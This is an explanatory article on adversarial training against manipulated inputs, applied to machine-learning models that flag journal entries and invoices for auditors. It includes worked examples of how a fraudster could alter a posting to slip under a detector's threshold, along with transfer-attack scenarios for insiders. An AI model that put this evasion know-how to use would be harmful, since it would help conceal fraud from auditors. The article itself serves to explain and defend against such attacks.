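# Adversarial training against manipulated inputs: what Madry et al. showed and how far it protects audit models

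## Audit models and how their inputs are manipulated

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, developers alter inputs until the model gets them wrong, then train it to get the altered inputs right. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The weakness it addresses matters most when someone benefits from a model's mistakes, such as a person with something to hide in the payments or accounts a model is checking.

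An audit model is a machine-learning model that flags records, transactions or documents for checking. The term isn't standard; auditors use the broader term "automated tools and techniques". One audit model might pick the supplier invoices that a clerk reads before payment, and another the accounting entries that an external auditor examines. Auditing an AI system is a different problem, because the model itself is under examination and its provider may alter its answers to the auditor in order to pass. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) analyses this kind of manipulation.

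### How a model tests journal entries

Companies build their accounts from journal entries. Each entry records an amount moving between accounts, with a date, the person who posted it and usually a short description. A single line of an entry is called a posting. International auditing standards require auditors to test these entries. But one client's ledger for a single year holds thousands to hundreds of thousands of postings (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026, *Machine learning for journal entry testing*), and an audit team can look closely at only a few. The older way to choose them is to apply "red-flag" rules, which pick out, for example, postings made late at night or repeated changes to a vendor's bank account (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2019, *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*).

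*AI in audit* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes how a fictional audit firm adds a model to such rules. The firm first checks that the ledger is complete and has the fields the tool needs: date, time, poster, description, value and account references. The model then scores how unusual each journal is compared with the client's other journals, while a set of pass/fail rules runs alongside. The model's score and the rule results are combined into a total, using weights the firm has chosen in advance. If the total is above a set threshold, the auditors must follow up the journal and gather evidence that it isn't fraudulent. A journal that fails a single rule, or that the model rates only slightly unusual, may fall below the threshold.

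In the FRC's example, the model flags some journals because their values are uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct. They then check the other journals with the same description, which the model had passed as normal, and discover that somebody had recorded the description wrongly. The mistake is innocent, but the example is relevant to manipulation because a text field that the client's own staff fill in determined which journals the model flagged for checking.

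### The vocabulary

A classifier takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "check" or "don't check". The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for a given input. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the loss small across many examples. To do this, it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker can instead take the gradient with respect to the input to find which small changes to a record would increase the loss fastest.

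Many audit models give each record a score and flag those above a decision threshold for someone to check. A false alarm is a flagged record with nothing wrong with it, and a missed case is a bad record that the model fails to flag. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but causes more false alarms, each of which takes an auditor's time.

Real misstatements are rare and almost never labeled, so detectors for journal entries usually learn without labels. They model what most postings look like and score each posting by how far it departs from that. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses each posting and reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error serves as both its training loss and its anomaly score. Attacks usually try to increase a model's loss, but somebody who wants to hide a posting from an autoencoder needs to reduce it.

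### What reaches the auditor

Gronewald and colleagues tested how well such detectors work when the auditor reads only the top of the list. They took four real, anonymised client ledgers, ranging from 3,461 to 279,975 postings, and altered 1.5 percent of the postings in each to plant five kinds of anomaly: an extreme amount, an extreme payment period, an account that appears nowhere else, a contra account (the account on the other side of the entry) that appears nowhere else, and a pair of accounts that never otherwise appear together. Nine detectors then ranked every posting, and the researchers counted the planted anomalies in the first 100.

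On the three smaller ledgers, the best detector by this count was a nearest-neighbour method, which scores a posting by its distance to the fifth most similar other posting. It placed between 29 and 42 planted anomalies in the first 100. On the largest ledger, three other detectors, two of them autoencoders, each placed 98 in the first 100, but on average at least 95.8 of those 98 were of a single kind, the never-used account. No detector found more than 15 percent of the never-used contra accounts within the first 100 postings on any ledger. This was because, in preparing the data for most of the detectors, the researchers gave each account its own column but described contra accounts mainly by how often they occur, so a new contra account barely stood out.

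The same study used a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them labelled as anomalous in eight categories. For five of the detectors, 96 to 99 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate entries to rarely used accounts, such as wages or rent. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked its first "cross-linked clearing", a payment matched to an unrelated transaction, at only 4,641. Even a model trained on the labels had none in its top 1,000. Spotting these clearings requires comparing two entries, but every model in the comparison scored each line separately.

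Letting a model learn from the auditor's verdicts raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of headings reached rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. Fraud under the headings the model didn't reach would probably still have been missed.

The anomalies were planted, the public ledger comes from the first author's own group, and nobody in the study tried to evade detection. One experiment still gives some indication of what evasion would achieve. The researchers varied the planted amounts and payment periods from five times the ledger's 99.9th percentile down to the percentile itself, and also made the unusual account pairs less conspicuous. With 3 percent of postings altered, the nearest-neighbour detector had 11, 24 and 36 fewer hits per 100 on the three smaller ledgers at the hardest setting than at the easiest. A fraudster gets much of that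 benefit just by taking smaller amounts.

### Why audit models attract manipulation

An honest error, such as an extra zero typed by a clerk, stays the same however the auditor looks for it, but a fraudster may try to avoid detection. An earlier edition of the FRC standard on fraud rates the risk of missing a fraudulent misstatement higher than that of missing an accidental one, because fraud may involve schemes to conceal it, including forgery, unrecorded transactions and lies to the auditor. A model cannot flag an unrecorded transaction because there is no entry to score. Schreyer and colleagues observe that fraudsters gradually find ways around red-flag rules, and that some disguise their postings by imitating regular ones. There is no obvious reason why they would stop when a model replaces the rules.

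The people an audit model checks also supply its inputs. An employee who posts a journal entry chooses its description, accounts and time of day, and a supplier writes its own invoices, so neither has to break into a system to manipulate the inputs. They gain from a missed case but have little use for a false alarm, except perhaps as a distraction. If auditors read a fixed number of entries, say the hundred the model ranks as most unusual, a manipulated posting doesn't have to look normal to escape review, as long as a hundred others look more unusual.

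### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong while the right answer stays the same. A false invoice with a new description is still false, so a model that accepts it has made a mistake. The model has not made a mistake if the fraudster withdraws the invoice.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces attacks of this sort on spam filters back to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and prompted most of the research since. For each correctly classified picture, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network give a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every picture they tried, with changes that were hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes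 averaging about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced some networks' accuracy to zero, whereas accuracy was still 51 percent under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable. Mixing adversarial examples back into the training data slightly reduced ordinary test error, but finding each example took a lot of computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation per example. The researchers trained a network on clean and adversarial digits in equal weight, continually making new adversarial examples against the network's current state. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9 percent, against 89.4 percent for the same kind of network without this training.

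That result also shows why the field needs two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a model gets right. For the digit network, it was about 99 percent with or without adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the share the model still gets right under a stated attack and a stated limit on the size of the change, written ε (epsilon). Under FGSM, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.25, adversarial training raised the digit network's robust accuracy from 10.6 to 82.1 percent. A robust accuracy figure means very little without its attack and ε, since a stronger attack or a larger ε can lower it.

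Accuracy can be misleading for audit models, even on unmanipulated inputs. If 1.5 percent of postings are bad, a model that flags nothing is 98.5 percent accurate. An evaluation therefore has to report missed cases and false alarms separately.

### Evasion and poisoning

NIST separates attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, as in all the examples so far. In poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the data the model learns from. Suppose a company trains a model on last year's approved and rejected invoices. A supplier who rewords this year's invoice to get it past the model is using evasion. If a supplier got dozens of false invoices approved last year and the model learned to treat them as normal, that supplier poisoned the model, even if they weren't trying to influence one.

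The distinction blurs with journal entries. Gronewald and colleagues fit each unsupervised detector on the same ledger it then scores, as an auditor with one client's books for one year would do, so every posting is both training data and test data. Their ledgers contained up to 912 postings in groups of six or more rows with identical fields. For those postings, the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour is zero, the lowest score the nearest-neighbour method can give. A fraudster who posted the same strange entry six times would therefore make all six look ordinary to that detector, though the study did not test this. A rule against duplicates would catch the entries, but between 3.9 and 19.8 percent of postings in these ledgers already repeat an earlier one in every field, so the rule would also raise many false alarms. Adversarial training in its usual form does not directly defend against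 this manipulation, because it assumes that the training data is clean and only the inputs are altered.

### What the manipulator knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters, and so can compute gradients exactly. In a black-box attack the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A transfer attack is a black-box attack by way of a stand-in: the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against the substitute, and uses them on the real one. NIST adds a "gray-box" range in between, for attackers who know, say, which features the model uses but not its parameters. What each kind of manipulator could plausibly know follows from their position:

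| | White-box | Black-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent employee | The parameters, if the job gives access to the audit software | Which entries the auditors asked about, often months later | Much or all of the ledger, enough to fit a substitute |
| Supplier | Nothing, unless an insider leaks the model | Which invoices the customer paid, queried or held | Its own invoices and their fate |
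| Outside fraudster | Nothing without a leak or a break-in | Whether a payment went through, perhaps after trials with small sums | Public or stolen records from other companies |

The employee's transfer attack looks the most worrying. When a second analyst reran the experiments of Gronewald and colleagues on another machine, six of the nine unsupervised detectors gave the same results wherever the two runs overlapped. An employee who can export the ledger and correctly guesses the detector and how the auditor prepares the data could therefore come close to reproducing the auditor's ranking. That would be nearly as good as a white-box attack. The main obstacle is that the auditor scores the whole year, but the employee has to choose an entry's details before the year is complete.

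Fooling a model is harder for outsiders who don't have its training data. Szegedy and colleagues split their digit data into two halves and trained a network on each. They then made adversarial examples with the smallest changes that would fool the first network. These examples caused 5.9 percent errors on the second network, against 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1, the second network's errors rose to 43 percent. An attacker with different data can still succeed but has to make larger changes, and larger changes to a payment or an invoice are more likely to cost money or be noticed.

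## Setting the limits of manipulation and finding the worst case

Before adversarial training can begin, a developer has to write down the perturbation set: all the changes that the developer assumes a manipulator could make to one input. During training, an attack searches this set for the change that raises the model's loss the most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as

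max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the original input, δ (delta) is the change, S is the perturbation set, y is the right answer, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most research defines the set by limiting the size of the change to at most ε. Suppose an audit model reads three features of a journal entry, all on the same scale, and an employee changes them by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. The size of this change depends on the measure:

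- ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any one feature, here 0.2.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, here the square root of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04, which is 0.3.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs, here 0.5.

With ε at 0.25, the employee's change is within the ℓ∞ limit but breaks the other two.

An ℓ∞ limit lets the manipulator change every feature at once, each by up to ε. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change across all features, so moving one leaves less for the others. An ℓ2 limit falls between these. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, each photo made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses the customary limits for CIFAR-10, 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 128/255 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limit lets every number move by about 0.03. The ℓ2 limit lets a single number move by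 half its range, but if all of them move equally, each can move by only about 0.009. For yes-or-no features, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest limiting how many features change, since each can only flip from one value to the other.

An altered input also has to stay within the valid range of each feature. *Mind the box* (2021) shows that, under an ℓ1 limit, an attack that applies the size limit first and then cuts off invalid values can leave part of the allowed change unused. For example, suppose two features are at 0.9 and 0.5, each with a maximum of 1, and the limit ε is 0.3. The attack's next step would raise them by 0.5 and 0.3. The nearest change within the ℓ1 limit is 0.25 and 0.05, but cutting the first feature off at 1 reduces this to 0.1 and 0.05, only half the allowed change. The nearest change that satisfies both limits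 is 0.1 and 0.2, which uses the full amount. In the paper's experiments, an existing attack became stronger when it used this exact calculation. Accounting records add further restrictions, such as debits having to equal credits.

### Keeping the right answer the same

The size limit stands in for the requirement that the change must not alter the correct answer, which is harder to write down. Carlini and colleagues point out that the usual definition assumes small changes meet this requirement. They add that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its damage. Fraud is similar, because a false invoice stays false even if its description is completely rewritten, although changes to words need their own limits. But if the supplier cuts the amount from $50,000 to $50, that removes almost all of the fraud.

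The set of allowed manipulations can also depend on the label. Carlini and colleagues note that people defending against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. An audit model's developer can likewise apply manipulations only to bad records, because few people would alter a genuine payment to get it flagged.

Mądry and colleagues give an example of a limit that breaks the condition. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can therefore turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell what it used to show. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy could be no better than 10 percent. An earlier study nevertheless reported 70 percent accuracy at an ε of 0.7, but the only attack used in its tests was FGSM, which must have missed the worst case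 on most of the pictures.

### When ε is too small or too large

It is natural to judge ε against the smallest change that would change an input's correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use this distance to describe two kinds of error. If ε is well below it, a change slightly larger than ε can fool the model without changing the correct answer. The protection can end abruptly. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier at an ε of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that limit.

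If ε is large enough for an alteration to change the right answer, some altered inputs keep labels that are now wrong, and the model learns to ignore a difference that matters. For example, an audit model might be trained on false payments that have been altered until they match genuine ones but are still labelled "check", and so learn to flag genuine payments.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that researchers had made this mistake with handwritten digits. They altered digits to look like other digits, within an ℓ∞ limit of ε, and asked 40 people to label them. They counted a digit as changed if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label. Their automated method changed 21 percent of digits at an ε of 0.3 and 37 percent at 0.4. When a member of the team edited digits by hand at 0.4, 88 percent changed.

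They then tested a model with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of the test digits, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that limit, the model gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the people only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but the limit was too large for the task because changes within it could alter which digit people saw. Choosing a smaller ε doesn't fully solve the problem, because some inputs need a smaller change than others before the right answer changes. Even models trained at an ε below 0.1 did worse on these altered digits than a model with no adversarial training.

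The customary limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, may also be too large for some photos. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust model at this limit and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test photos. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered photos, and by their labels 727 no longer fitted the original class. The exact number is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the same team, but some of the model's apparent mistakes were clearly reasonable answers to a changed picture.

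### Choosing ε in practice

The precision of the data gives a minimum for ε. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel in steps of 1/255, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't react to changes too small to be stored. In a ledger, the equivalent would be a difference of less than a cent. Choosing a value above that minimum is a matter of judgment. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) states that, as far as the researchers know, earlier work had picked ε arbitrarily for each dataset. It proposes choosing the ε at which an attack removes a target share of the model's correct answers. If the target is one half, for example, a model with 90 percent clean accuracy gets the ε that brings it down to 45 percent. This makes results on different datasets easier to compare, but it is a poor way to choose protection for an audit model, because a fragile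 model would get a small ε even if fraudsters could easily make large changes.

The same limit can also allow very different changes in different features. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes tests on patient records with every feature scaled to run from −1 to 1, using ε values as high as 2, the full width of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that an attack at the high end could turn an age of 20 into 60, which a clinician would easily notice. Setting a separate limit for each kind of feature helps. For a detector of malicious instructions in text, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) sets ε for each of two blocks of features at 25 percent of the block's average absolute value. This accounts for differences in scale, but someone who knows the data still has to decide whether a change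 of that size is plausible.

Developers rarely know how much an attacker will change an input. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) therefore draws ε from a range during training instead of fixing it. Choosing a large ε to be safe can greatly reduce accuracy on clean inputs. With the training method in *SORA* (2026), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9 to 67.7 percent as the training ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The size of the drop varies with the data. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), raising ε from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy only slightly.

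### One step: FGSM

Once the set is fixed, the attack has to search it. FGSM does so in a single step:

altered input = x + ε · sign(gradient)

The gradient here is with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Suppose a simple fraud model has three features. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, then adds the results and a constant to get a score called the logit. It converts the logit to a probability of fraud, 1 / (1 + e^−logit), and flags any entry with a probability of at least 0.5. A fraudulent entry with a logit of 0.5 has a probability of 0.62, so the model flags it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the loss for this entry is 0.474.

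For a fraudulent entry, the gradient is the probability minus 1, multiplied by the weights, or about −0.76, 0.38 and −0.19. If ε is 0.2, FGSM lowers the first and third features by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The logit falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7, from 0.5 to −0.2. The probability of fraud drops to 0.45, and the model no longer flags the entry. The loss rises to 0.798.

No other change within the ℓ∞ limit lowers the logit further, because every feature already lowers it as much as it can. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM finds the worst case exactly for models of this kind, where the largest possible shift in the logit is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest ε at which the entry can escape detection is therefore 0.5 divided by 3.5, or about 0.14. In their test, a model of this type told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent, which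 FGSM raised to 99 percent at an ε of 0.25.

The choice of measure can decide whether the fraud succeeds. With ε at 0.2 in each case, the worst changes to the same entry are:

| Limit | Worst change to the three features | Fall in logit | Probability of fraud | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −0.2, +0.2, −0.2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | No |
| ℓ2 | −0.17, +0.09, −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.51 | Yes |
| ℓ1 | −0.2, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | Yes |

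Under ℓ2, the best change moves the features in proportion to their weights. Under ℓ1, it uses the whole allowance on the feature with the largest weight.

By the same formula, changes too small to notice can have a large effect. With 100 features whose absolute weights average 1, an ε of 0.01 can shift the logit by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Against an autoencoder, where the fraudster needs a lower loss, the step subtracts ε · sign(gradient) instead of adding it.

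### Many steps: PGD

FGSM measures the gradient only at the original input, so it can go wrong if the loss curves on the way to the edge of the set. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that neural networks behave almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly on networks made of many linear pieces joined together, and found significantly more bends along the FGSM direction than along random ones. A single straight step is therefore less reliable in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

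Projected gradient descent (PGD) checks the gradient again after each small step. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point, and move every feature by a small step α (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
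4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round is

next input = Π(current input + α · sign(gradient at the current input))

where Π stands for the projection. Suppose a feature began at 0.50, ε is 0.2 and the feature has reached 0.68. A step of 0.05 would take it to 0.73, so the projection returns it to 0.70. The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

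An example with one feature shows how FGSM and PGD differ when the loss is curved. The loss is 1 + sin(3δ), with the angle in radians and δ between −1 and 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and increases with δ. FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, past the peak, where the loss is only 1.14. PGD, started at 0 for comparison and taking steps of 0.25, reaches a loss of 1.68 at δ = 0.25 and 2.00 at δ = 0.5. The peak is exactly 2, at about δ = 0.52.

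On real networks the gap can be much wider. Madry and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training. Its accuracy was 95.2 percent on unmodified photos, 32.7 percent under FGSM, and 4.1 percent under seven steps of PGD. Increasing PGD to 20 steps lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 3.5 percent.

### Step size and the best point

The steps must be small enough to follow the curve and numerous enough to cross the set. A common setting for an ε of 8/255, which Bartoldson and colleagues use, is ten steps of 2/255. A feature can then travel up to 20/255 in total, enough to cross the set's full width of 16/255. A smaller ε typically needs smaller steps, according to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tuned the step size separately for each ε.

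Some attacks are a compromise between FGSM and PGD. The text detector with separate limits for its two blocks of features trains on one of these. The attack starts from a random point, takes one step of 1.25 times ε and then clips the result to the limit. It needs only one gradient calculation per example, but it can't change direction if the gradient changes along the way.

PGD with a fixed step size can also overshoot the best point it finds. In the curved example, the loss is still rising very slightly at δ = 0.5, so the next step goes to 0.75, where the loss is only 1.78. The gradient there points left, so the following step goes back to 0.5, and the search keeps alternating between these two points. As a result, it gives a loss of 2.00 if it stops after four steps but 1.78 if it stops after five. To avoid this, the search can record the point with the highest loss so far and return that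 point instead of the last one.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which does this automatically. It starts with a step size of twice ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. In the curved example, halving the step three times from δ = 0.5 would bring the search to 0.53, almost exactly at the peak.

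Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the standard loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.0 percent under Auto-PGD and 54.8 percent under the ordinary version that most often did best. The main advantage of Auto-PGD is that nobody has to guess a good step size for each new model.

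### Several starting points

Even a perfectly tuned search can miss the worst case. In the curved example, the loss is lowest at about δ = −0.52 and rises from there towards the left edge of the set, so a search that starts at −0.8 moves to −1 and the projection keeps it there. The loss at −1 is 0.86, lower than the loss of the unaltered input. About 24 percent of random starting points between −1 and 1 lead to −1. If the attack makes three independent random starts and keeps the result with the highest loss, the chance that all three end at −1 is about 1.3 percent.

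Using more random starts can make an attack stronger even when adding steps makes little difference. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 100 steps lowered its robust accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 percent. When an outside evaluator combined 100 steps with 1,000 random starts, accuracy fell to 52.9 percent. The evaluator used only 1,000 test photos, but the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

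Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starts when testing a defence. They also suggest doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early. Neither check proves that the attack has found the worst case. PGD can find a harmful change, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. However, Madry and colleagues found that searches from many random starts ended at very similar losses.

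## Training on clean and manipulated examples

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training keeps the average but replaces each example's loss with the worst loss anywhere in its perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

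The part in brackets is the attacker's search, and the outer part is the developer's choice of parameters. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 paper on minimising the maximum risk.

The perturbation set includes the unchanged input, so the worst loss is never lower than the clean loss. A model with a low worst loss therefore also does well on ordinary inputs. With the logarithmic loss used for the fraud model in the previous section, a worst loss below 0.693 means that the model gives the right answer a probability above one half under any manipulation within the limit. PGD may miss the worst case, so a loss below 0.693 under PGD is evidence of this, but not a guarantee.

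Training on random changes is a poor substitute for training on manipulated examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε. It still got 86.2 percent of FGSM examples wrong, compared with 89.4 percent for an ordinary network. Random changes help little because they rarely make a training example harder for the model.

### One training step

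Training repeats the following steps, usually many thousands of times:

1. Draw a small batch of records and their right answers from the training data.
2. Attack the current model, searching each record's perturbation set for the change that raises the loss most.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered records, using the original right answers.
4. Calculate the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, treating the altered records as fixed, and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
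5. Discard the altered records and draw the next batch.

Some recipes also include clean records in steps 3 and 4. Mądry and colleagues use only one random start per attack in training because each example comes up many times, with a new start each time.

The fraud model from the previous section has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. Suppose its constant is −0.3 and the fraudulent entry's features are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives the same logit of 0.5 as before. With ε at 0.2, the attack changes the features to 0.3, 0.5 and 0, and the logit falls to −0.2. The gradient for the constant is the probability of fraud minus 1, here −0.55, and the gradient for each weight is that number times the altered feature. If the developer subtracts half of each gradient from its parameter, the weights become 2.08, −0.86 and 0.50, and the constant becomes −0.03. A new attack on the updated model can lower the logit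 only to 0.17. The worst-case loss has fallen from 0.798 to 0.612, and the model now flags the entry even after the worst allowed change.

Part of that improvement came from the higher constant, which raises the fraud score of every entry, including genuine ones. Genuine entries in the batch counteract this, because their loss increases when their fraud scores rise. Bad records may be scarce, however. If 1.5 percent of postings are bad, about 62 percent of random batches of 32 contain none. A developer who alters only bad records would therefore need to sample them at a higher rate than they occur in the data, and then check that this hasn't caused too many false alarms.

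### Why the attacks must be renewed

A change that fools one version of a model may not fool the next. The attack on the fraudulent entry raised its second feature because that feature had a negative weight. If training later made that weight positive, the same change would make the entry look more suspicious, and the model would learn little from it. The worst-case change would then be to lower the feature.

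Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples carried over between their ordinary and adversarially trained digit networks. Examples made against the trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9 percent of the time, less than half as often as examples made against the ordinary network itself. Examples made against the ordinary network fooled the trained one 19.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the 17.9 percent for examples made against the trained network itself. Examples made against an older network can therefore remain useful, but a developer can't count on it.

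Training doesn't have to include attacks from the first step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained networks for about 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They used only clean photos for the first 10,000 steps and found no significant harm from the delay. Longer delays of up to 40,000 steps reduced accuracy under large changes by as much as 4 percent.

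### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the altered records as fixed, even though the worst alteration to each record can change when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, explains why the update often doesn't need to account for this.

A tiny change in the parameters can affect a record's worst loss in two ways. It changes the loss at the current worst point, and it may also move the worst point. If the worst point is inside the set, the loss is level there, so moving it slightly makes almost no difference. If the worst point is in a corner of the set, as in the fraud example, it usually stays there. Only the first effect matters, and the ordinary gradient at the worst point measures it:

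gradient of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Here δ* is the worst change, and both gradients are with respect to θ. For a batch, the developer averages these gradients over the records.

This version of the theorem assumes that the gradient of the loss varies continuously with the parameters and the change to the input, that the attack has found the true maximum, and that only one change reaches it. All three assumptions can fail for neural networks.

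Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The kink at zero means that the loss doesn't have a gradient everywhere, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land on such a point. They also accept that PGD finds only local maxima, but argue that the gradient at a local maximum still helps against a manipulator confined to the part of the set where that point is the worst. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that training works well in practice against the kind of change it covered. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a poor search can still leave training stuck, because the gradient at a wrongly chosen point can be zero even when the model could still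 improve.

The third assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two different changes to a record, A and B, both produce a loss of 1. The gradient is (2, 1) under A and (−1, 1) under B. If the attack returns A, the developer moves the parameters by −0.1 times A's gradient, which lowers them by 0.2 and 0.1. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises, which increases the worst loss from 1 to 1.1. A smaller step would reduce this increase but not eliminate it. Lowering only the second parameter by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

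*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample of this kind to a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues. According to the corollary, stepping against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. Its proof shows only that stepping along the gradient raises that loss, and when several changes to the input tie for the worst loss, the opposite step may raise it too.

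Latorre and colleagues' remedy combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which discusses the method for text models, describes it as a search for the best weighted average. In the example above, one-third of A's gradient plus two-thirds of B's gives (0, 1), the direction that lowers both losses. In tests on CIFAR-10, the method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. PGD training still performed better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

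Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties probably aren't, because Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with very similar losses around the same input. With a near-tie, an update of ordinary size can have the same effect. The better argument for using the gradient at the worst case is that it worked in their experiments, where the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. But *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the quality of the search directly affects how robust the trained classifier is.

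### A weighted sum, and what it does to the weights

Goodfellow and colleagues add the clean loss to the loss on the FGSM version of the same example:

a × L(θ, x, y) + (1 − a) × L(θ, x + FGSM change, y)

Goodfellow et al. set a, the weight on the clean loss, to 0.5. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. For the fraudulent entry, the clean loss is 0.474 and the adversarial loss is 0.798, so weighting them equally gives a combined loss of 0.636.

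With a model this simple, the adversarial term has an exact formula:

adversarial loss = ln(1 + e^−(m − ε × sum of absolute weights))

The margin m is the logit for a fraudulent entry and the negative of the logit for a genuine one. The attack reduces the entry's margin from 0.5 to −0.2. Under attack, large weights increase the loss unless they add enough to the margin to compensate. The entry's third feature is 0.2, the same as ε, so the manipulator can reduce it to zero. This is why the adversarial training step above left that feature's weight at 0.5. The same kind of step on the clean entry would have raised the weight to 0.54.

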